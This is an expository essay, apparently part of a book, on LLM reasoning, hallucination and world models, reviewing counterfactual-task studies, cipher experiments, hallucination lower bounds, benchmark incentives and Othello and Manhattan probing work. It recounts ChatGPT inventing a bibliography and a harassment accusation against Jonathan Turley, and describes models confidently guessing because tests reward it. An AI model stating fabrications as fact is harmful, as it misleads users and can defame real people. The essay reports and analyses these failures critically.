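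The pattern of a model's errors sometimes reveals memorisation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Accuracy usually fell from the first letter of the answer to the third. GPT-4o's accuracy held steady only for ordinary English words with a shift of three, the shift that Julius Caesar used and that textbooks show. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorised some of those words together with their encoded forms.

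### Three ways to get a right answer

The sum 27 + 35 = 62 can illustrate the difference between recall, interpolation and generalisation. If a model's training data included this sum, the model can recall the answer. If the data included thousands of similar sums but not this one, the model can interpolate by applying a familiar pattern to a new case that lies among the old ones. Generalisation, in the sense that matters for Goertzel's argument, requires the model to keep applying the underlying idea of addition when the familiar pattern would give a wrong answer.

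Base 9 is such a case. It has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, the solver starts with 7 + 5, which makes twelve, or one nine and three units, and so writes 3 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A model that answers 62 has recalled or interpolated from ordinary base 10 arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks on this principle. Each has a usual version and one or more "counterfactual" versions that keep the method but change a rule. The researchers also checked whether the model understood the new rule, for example by asking which number comes after a given one in base 9. The table gives some of GPT-4's results, in per cent, with prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

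| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Understanding of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Locating objects from compass directions | North and south swap | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
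| Locating objects from compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 lost nearly all of its apparent skill there. It lost much less on logic. GPT-4 also did better with more common rules. It scored higher in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to ordinary arithmetic.

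Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. They treat reasoning and reciting as compatible, because models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones too. The study did not compare the models with people. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt given enough time, which is plausible, but most people would also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to answer quickly.

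Adding worked examples to the prompt greatly improved GPT-4's arithmetic. In base 9, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 48.1% with one example and to 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8 it reached 99.9%. The network had not changed, so it must have been able to do most of this arithmetic all along. Describing the rule was not enough to make it use the right procedure, but a series of examples usually was. In-context learning therefore closed most of the gap, though in base 9 the improvement was levelling off before it had closed completely.

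### The pull of likely words

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what errors next-token prediction should cause. They predicted that LLMs would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

Ciphers are a good test of this. To decode *FDW* with a shift of three, the solver moves each letter back three places and gets *CAT*, whatever the word means. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make jumbled versions, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length and shuffled the result, producing strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble.

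GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how often the shift appears on the internet. It decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It got at least half right with a shift of thirteen, the other common shift, which online forums use to hide spoilers. It scored below 3% on every remaining shift. When the researchers encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of twelve, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

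Tokens cannot explain much of this, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. The effect also appeared when GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, which does not require handling individual letters. It scored 97% when the correct answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not.

These errors differ from reciting a stored answer, because GPT-4's training data probably never included the apocalypse sentence as the solution to that cipher. The model produced fluent English of about the right length, as we might expect from a system trained to continue text. This is some of the best evidence for Goertzel's third premise, that the failures come from how the systems are built, though it suggests the cause is what training rewards more than the transformer itself. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that LLMs can never do such tasks, but they expect any errors a model still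 makes to follow a pattern.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Other psychologists thought the models could reason about problems that were new to them. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem. In a letter-string problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The researchers invented another kind, the digit matrices, in which the solver has to find the missing entry in a grid of digits that follows a hidden rule. GPT-3 did better on these than the human participants.

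Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) objected that these methods could not establish a general ability to reason without examples. Hodel and West changed the letter problems to use a reordered alphabet, which began *x y l k w b f z t n j r*. In this alphabet, *x y l k* might change to *x y l w*, because *w* follows *k*. By the same rule, *z t n j* becomes *z t n r*, while a solver using the normal alphabet would answer *z t n k*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found the same with shuffled alphabets and with symbols in place of letters. They also tested 136 people, who did significantly better than the GPT models, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026).

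Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new problems also test counting. To find the letter one or two places after *j*, a solver has to locate *j* in an unfamiliar list, and LLMs were known to be bad at that. Webb and his colleagues gave the problems to about 200 people and two versions of GPT-4. The plain version did worse than the people. The other version, which could write and run short programs and used them to look up the positions of letters, did not differ significantly from the people. Of the model's wrong answers, 46% followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people.

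This is a good reply, but the comparison changed more than one thing. Plain GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length and usually did. Some of its improvement may have come from those extra steps rather than from the counting. The version with code also attempted only 120 problems, against 600 for the plain version, and finding no significant difference from people in a sample of that size does not prove that it matched them.

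When Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended their work to other problems in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they moved the blank in the digit matrices from the last cell to another one. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that this hardly affected people, but the models struggled. Solving these matrices doesn't require counting through a strange alphabet, so trouble with counting cannot explain this result. The GPT models evidently could find abstract rules, since they solved a type of problem that had not existed before, but small changes in presentation could make them fail.

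Webb and colleagues also suggest that in-context learning may be a form of analogy, because it seems to depend on comparing the current case with similar ones earlier in the prompt. If so, the models used the same ability for the sixteen base-9 examples and the music tags as for the letter strings.

### Which gaps closed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran part of their earlier study with o1 and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. GPT-4 had formed words from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time and from the second letters only 3% of the time, but o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. The gap came back when the tasks became harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting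 them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

The o1 model still did better when the correct answer was likely text. On the cipher, it decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. Its worst result was almost as good as GPT-4's best, but the gap between its best and worst results was, if anything, larger than GPT-4's. It also wrote longer chains of reasoning when the answer was unlikely. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting, still decoded shift ciphers better when the prompt supplied a strategy.

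Models also got better at analogies, although the studies used different tests. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* describes a 2024 study by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on one type of problem but GPT-4 did not. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), every model scored between 83% and 91% on analogies.

Models still often failed in 2025 when familiar problems were altered. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) slightly changed the conditions of 158 school-level problems so that the well-known solution no longer applied. Scores often fell by more than half, and by over 60% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Long reasoning brought no advantage on the altered problems. Some of these failures may be less serious than they look, since a model could mistake a small change to a famous puzzle for a misprint.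 *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, partly addresses this doubt. The familiar wording led reasoning models to the familiar answer, so they tended to fail on famous puzzles that had been made trivially easy, even when they could solve a problem with the same logic and a different story.

The closest successor to the base-9 test is *MatheMagic* (2025), in which the model must work out altered rules of arithmetic from examples. Even the strongest models it tested often gave the answer that is correct in ordinary arithmetic. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did not fix this problem in smaller models. A model with 7 billion weights scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% when the premises contradicted what it had learned.

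Newer systems have since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't show the limits of the leading LLMs of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap has narrowed further, but those games have no familiar wrong answer for a model to recall, so a model could do well on them and still wrongly give the usual solution when someone changes one detail of a well-known problem.

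## Hallucination and the difference between plausible and true

GPT-4's invented sentence about the apocalypse was harmless because whoever had encoded the message could see that the answer was wrong. Such inventions do more damage when someone asks a chatbot a factual question and has no original to check the answer against. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces in the same plausible form as a true one. The term usually excludes mistakes that a simple rule would expose, such as a misspelling or a wrong sum, which many researchers class as ordinary errors.

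A hallucination also differs from a lie. A liar says what he believes to be false in order to deceive someone, and a chatbot's false sentence is not evidence of either that belief or that aim. Goertzel suggests that "bullshit" may be more accurate. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for the talk of someone who cares what effect his words have but not whether they are true. The term fits the first stage of training well, since the penalty depends on which token came next and not on whether the sentence was true, but it fits a finished chatbot less well because training on human feedback rewards accuracy to some extent.

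### An invented bibliography and a false accusation

Goertzel quotes a user who asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists. ChatGPT gave five titles with web links, among them "Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists" by Peter J. Cameron. The user had found little on Google and was delighted, but ChatGPT had made up every reference and link. Some of the named authors had real publication pages, which did not list these titles. One link led to an unrelated paper on "Grain mixes for subgrade layers".

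His other main example comes from the Washington Post. A lawyer in California, working on a research study, asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. The list included the law professor Jonathan Turley. According to ChatGPT, he had made suggestive comments to a student and tried to touch her on a class trip to Alaska, and the source was a March 2018 Washington Post article. There was no such article and no such trip, and Turley said nobody had ever accused him of harassment.

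Goertzel finds invented events more worrying than invented references, because a user who looks up a reference soon discovers that it doesn't exist. But not everyone checks references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting made-up court cases they believed were real.

Goertzel attributes such inventions to training that rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. The invented title "Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists" is the sort a mathematician might have used.

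If this is right, models should be reliable on facts that many texts repeat and unreliable on rare ones, and they are. LLMs seldom get the capital of a country wrong. But when researchers asked three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. We can't tell from this explanation how many such errors to expect, or whether cleaner data or a different network would prevent them.

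### Why facts seen once set a floor

Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2023 paper offers an answer to both questions. It begins with the difference between predicting text and telling the truth. A phone keyboard that suggests *sandwich* or *salad* after *tuna* is working well. If a program uses the same probabilities to write sentences about who ate what, where and when, the sentences will look normal, but nearly all of them will be false.

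Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts by a rule. It relies on Alan Turing's method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 are the only ones of their species in the net. The estimated chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught is then 20%. If every species had turned up several times, a new one would be unlikely.

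Facts in text behave the same way. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the data did not contain.

The other ingredient is calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. Next-token prediction pushes a model towards calibration, because rescaling probabilities that are systematically too high or too low would reduce the penalty. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that were not in its training data. The training data doesn't indicate which of these are true, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability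 goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, $s$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 364. With 100 million examples, the middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8%. The often-quoted "at least 20%" is the value the bound approaches as the data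 grows. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate that calibration allows.

The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how many more the data has missed. A model may have memorised every birthday that appeared once, so its errors need not concern those people.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. When they disturbed the calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

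None of this depends on the transformer. Some researchers had blamed hallucination on generating text one token at a time, since a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as probabilities for successive tokens, so the training task is statistically the same either way. The 2025 paper makes the point more general by using the language model as a classifier. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and it counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model is calibrated and there are many more possible falsehoods than truths, its rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Any system that learns the probabilities of text will therefore state falsehoods wherever the text gives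 it no way to tell true from false.

### How a model can escape the floor

The title of the 2023 paper is stronger than its result. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because their lower bound on the hallucination rate applies only to calibrated models, and a model can stop being calibrated by abstaining.

Suppose the birthday model's training text always gives a date. If the model gives the dates it has learned and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else, it never makes a false statement. But it abstains about 20% of the time, while the text never does, so $\delta$ is about 0.2 and the floor drops to zero. The 2025 version lets the training text include some abstentions, but a calibrated model then abstains only about as often as the text does. The theorem rules out a model that both imitates such text faithfully and is always right.

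Other assumptions make the floor too low for real systems. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods and that users ask the same kinds of questions as appear in the text, but real training data is full of mistakes and people ask odd questions. The theorem's definition of a fact is also peculiar. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala define facts as whatever the source of the documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

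The floor also explains the false accusation against Turley much better than it explains Goertzel's other example, the invented references. The accusation consists of arbitrary details about a person, a place, a date and a newspaper. Most such combinations are false, and no text would have recorded that this particular trip never took place. Books and articles, however, are rarely mentioned only once, because authors list them on their pages, publishers advertise them and other writers cite them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need to invent references. A more likely cause is that a network compresses millions of titles into weights that also have to store everything else, which makes it less reliable than a plain database of the same titles.

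### A proof that applies to every computer

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output. They prove that every model a computer can run will hallucinate on at least one possible task.

Such results rest on an old technique called diagonalisation. Given any list of models that a program could generate and a numbered list of questions, one can define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by methods such as writing out its reasoning, and that outside aids and human supervision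 are therefore indispensable.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with Turley or the bibliography. It constructs the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about questions that people ask. A program that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, and hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply in its title. The proof's definition of hallucination is also broader than the usual one, since it includes "I don't know" whenever the question has another correct answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates in the ordinary sense. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

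The proof is too general to support Goertzel's argument. It applies to every computer program, including Hyperon and other AGI software, so it can't show that LLMs are worse placed than those alternatives.

### Exams that reward guessing

If abstaining removes the floor, companies could presumably train their models to abstain, and to some extent they have, but chatbots still make things up. In November 2025 researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and the other two gave wrong answers just as confidently. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

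In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame the tests that companies use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and abstaining has none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, might still score it below an answer containing factual errors.

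They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%, and a penalty of nine points would raise it to 90%.

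Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, show the effect of abstaining. Of two small OpenAI models from 2025, the older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini does better, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

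They then told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. It now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the added instruction alone raised the error rate from about a fifth to over three quarters. The earlier, lower rate had therefore depended almost entirely on when the model abstained rather than on how much information it had stored.

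Incentives are still an incomplete explanation. The survey of ten tests shows that they reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in finished models they cause. Companies can penalise errors in their own training regardless of how public rankings score them, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in a theory that partly blames other people's tests.

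### Using a model's own doubt

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in it distinguishes a guess from a well-supported answer, and there is good evidence that something does. Before GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, the probabilities it gave its answers on a multiple-choice exam matched fairly closely how often those answers were right, although the extra training made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala also cite work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues from 2022 and by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell from 2023, among others, on detecting hallucinations from the model alone. These methods examine the network's internal values or token probabilities, or ask the model further questions.

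We would expect this from Goertzel's diagnosis. A network trained only to predict text can use information about uncertainty, because it needs to spread its probability over many dates when the date is uncertain. But the program still samples one of those dates and prints it, and to the reader it looks as certain as any other date.

A simple way to spot a possible hallucination is to ask the model the same question more than once and see whether its answers agree. When the 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn. In February 2026 the researchers tested this method on four leading reasoning models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system kept the first answer,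 and if they didn't, it replied "I don't know". The table gives the results in per cent. The figures for wrong answers are differences between published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

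The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models, and one third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions. It also removed some of every model's correct answers, so a company that looks only at accuracy might reject it. The check misses any mistake that a model makes twice in the same way.

Without the check, the models evidently did not use their own uncertainty well enough to abstain when they should have, even when told how they would be scored. The researchers also ran versions of the questions that offered 75% or 90% of the credit for "I don't know", which gives the same break-even points as penalties of three and nine points. The models generally abstained more often, but without the check all four still scored less than they would have by answering nothing.

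These error rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because few people ask questions as obscure as which years Santa Anna was vice president. The companies have also released newer models since February. The figures are more useful for showing how much error rates depend on how often a model declines to answer than for estimating how often the chatbots of late 2026 are wrong.

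### Looking things up and reasoning longer

Retrieval addresses the problem by supplying the missing fact. The program searches a database or the web and adds the passages it finds to the context window, so that the model can answer from them. A model that has an obituary in its input no longer has to guess the date. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since a program could check the answer against the document and discard it if the two conflict. Retrieval would also have helped with Goertzel's bibliography, even if the catalogue contained only titles already in the training data.

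Several studies have found that retrieval reduces hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA. Since the best of the four models in the table scored only 71% several months later, those near-perfect scores probably came from systems that could search. But retrieval helps only if the system uses it, and none of the chatbots that invented a meaning for "PGGB" had searched the web. For questions with no answer online, such as a private person's birthday, the model must still abstain or guess.

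Long chains of reasoning help with a different kind of error. DeepSeek-V3, which receives tokens rather than letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out, checked each letter and found the single D. But reasoning cannot produce a birthday that was never in the data. The four models in the table were all reasoning models, and so was o4-mini, which had 76.8% wrong answers.

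### The cause that fits best

Of the four things "architecture" can mean, what training rewards explains hallucination best. The first stage rewards likely text, so any network that learns the task well will hallucinate at some minimum rate. Later training can instead reward a model for declining to answer, and the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests how much this can help. The network itself better explains miscounted letters and perhaps invented references. Having nowhere to look things up also matters, but companies have added search without replacing the LLM at the centre of the system.

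Goertzel was therefore largely right about the cause, but his conclusion about the cure is harder to defend. He allowed that training a transformer together with a database of facts, or having it output a measure of its confidence, might partly solve the problem. A thorough solution, he thought, would need a different design that compares hypotheses with reality at a more basic level, preferably through its own experience of acting in the world. But a person who is asked for a stranger's birthday also has nothing to compare a guess with, and simply says they don't know. To match this, a chatbot needs to abstain when it should and look things up when it can, and neither ability obviously requires a new architecture. The 2026 results leave in doubt whether companies can train models to abstain without losing too many good answers. GPT-5-mini kept its errors down to 20.8% by declining to answer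 63.2% of the questions, including some that it got right when told to guess.

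## World models and grounding

A chatbot that looks up facts and abstains when its confidence is low will make fewer false statements, but it may still lack a consistent representation of how the things it describes are related. Researchers call this a world model. Goertzel defines it as a part of a cognitive system whose own parts correspond to the parts of something real, with relationships that mirror the real ones. In a metro map, for example, each dot stands for a station, and a line joins two dots when trains run directly between those stations.

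The claim that an LLM has a world model can mean several things. The weakest version is that researchers can read information about the world out of the network's internal numbers. A stronger one is that the network uses this information to produce its output. The strongest is that the information is coherent enough to give right answers in situations the training data did not cover. A system can satisfy a weaker version without satisfying a stronger one. For example, a security recording contains information about traffic but does not use it, and a driver can use a map that is wrong in places.

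### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player must know each disc's current colour, which can change many times during a game.

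Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four in the centre start out filled). It was not given the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games.

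To find out whether the network tracked the board, researchers trained probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses the numbers the network computes at one layer to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only multiply those numbers by weights and add them up, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one more layer got 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the board information came mostly from the network's training.

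A more powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself, so a linear probe's success is more convincing. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a linear probe to work by changing the labels. Their probe classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, and it was right up to 99.6% of the time. Earlier linear probes, which classified discs as black or white, had failed because the players alternate. A pattern of numbers that means "mine" for square E6 means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so no single set of weights can translate it into a colour for both. Goertzel summarises the result in terms of black and white squares, which are the labels that the earlier linear probes had failed on.

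Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the finding with other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

Othello-GPT processes only moves, so it could be a poor guide to models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Llama 2, which was trained on such text. They gave it the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news stories, and trained linear probes on its internal numbers. The probes could estimate where a place is and when a person lived or an event happened. This supports only the weakest claim, because texts tend to mention neighbouring towns together, and a network could pick up a rough map from them but never use it to answer a question about distance.

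### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its internal board by altering it. They took an unfinished game and chose a square, such as E6, on which to change a white disc to black. Without changing the list of moves, they adjusted the network's internal numbers at the last move, starting at the fourth layer, until the probe reported a black disc on E6. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer because those layers also take in information from earlier moves, which still implied a white disc.

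Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. The network could not have stored games that led to those boards, so it must have been calculating legal moves from the board itself.

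Nanda and colleagues got an equally good result by adding a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. But they also found that the board model does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Altering the board model still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network used both a shortcut and the board model.

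### Good directions from a bad map

The strongest claim needs evidence that a model can draw new inferences, and Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick provided some in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They used prompts to connect words with colours or with positions in a small grid, then asked about words the prompts had not covered. According to Goertzel, a model given examples of north and east could work out south and west, and one given examples of reds could name blues. A model could also identify left in a rotated grid after an example of right. He accepts that this goes beyond memorising surface details, but he calls these problems and Othello "toy" worlds because they have few parts and the examples cover nearly all the relationships between them.

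In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a larger world, the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections. They represented each taxi journey as a start, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or southeast, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases.

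A model's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues show why with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in over 99% of positions, though it stores nothing about the board.

They therefore introduced two tests, called compression and distinction. In the compression test, two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. The same turns are legal for both from there on, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations. In the distinction test, the taxis are in different situations, and the model has to recognise continuations that are legal for one but not the other. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The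 table gives results in per cent.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 74 |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

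Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same random-walk network after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal numbers at least nine times out of ten. They also edited the taxi's encoded position, much as Li and colleagues had changed the disc. When they shifted it to another intersection one move from the destination, the network chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, and in none without the edit.

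The network had trouble keeping track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long journeys far from the destination the signal for the current position weakens, so the pattern for a different intersection can be stronger than the correct one. Vafa and colleagues had based their map on journeys with a median distance of 32 moves between start and destination, while training journeys started 9 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal, the share of journeys with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

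The compression test had also pointed to the wrong cause. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner, including 94 pairs that had failed the test. In every pair, the network represented the correct corner for both routes, and the errors arose later, when it continued them. This diagnosis is incomplete, since strengthening the signal raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, but it shows that strange output doesn't prove the network's map is wrong.

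The original conclusion is much better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in the two networks. These networks gave excellent directions with little of the map that such directions seem to require, but they performed very poorly when a taxi left its route.

Much of the difference came from the training data. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Li's Othello networks: the network trained on random games passed the new tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. The championship set was far smaller, at about 140,000 games, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the network trained on 31 million routes with altered distances had the lowest compression score. Good players and efficient drivers avoid most possible positions and routes, so their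 records omit much of the world. Ordinary writing may have a similar gap, since people seldom write down what everyone already knows.

The shape of the network also mattered. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the Manhattan task from adding layers and hardly any from widening the network with longer vectors. Extra width did not help in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison either. A narrow network with 48 layers completed 77.5% of journeys with frequent detours, compared with 63.1% for a much wider one with the same number of layers. The narrow network's map was no better, but the network lost its position less often.

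### Orbits without gravity

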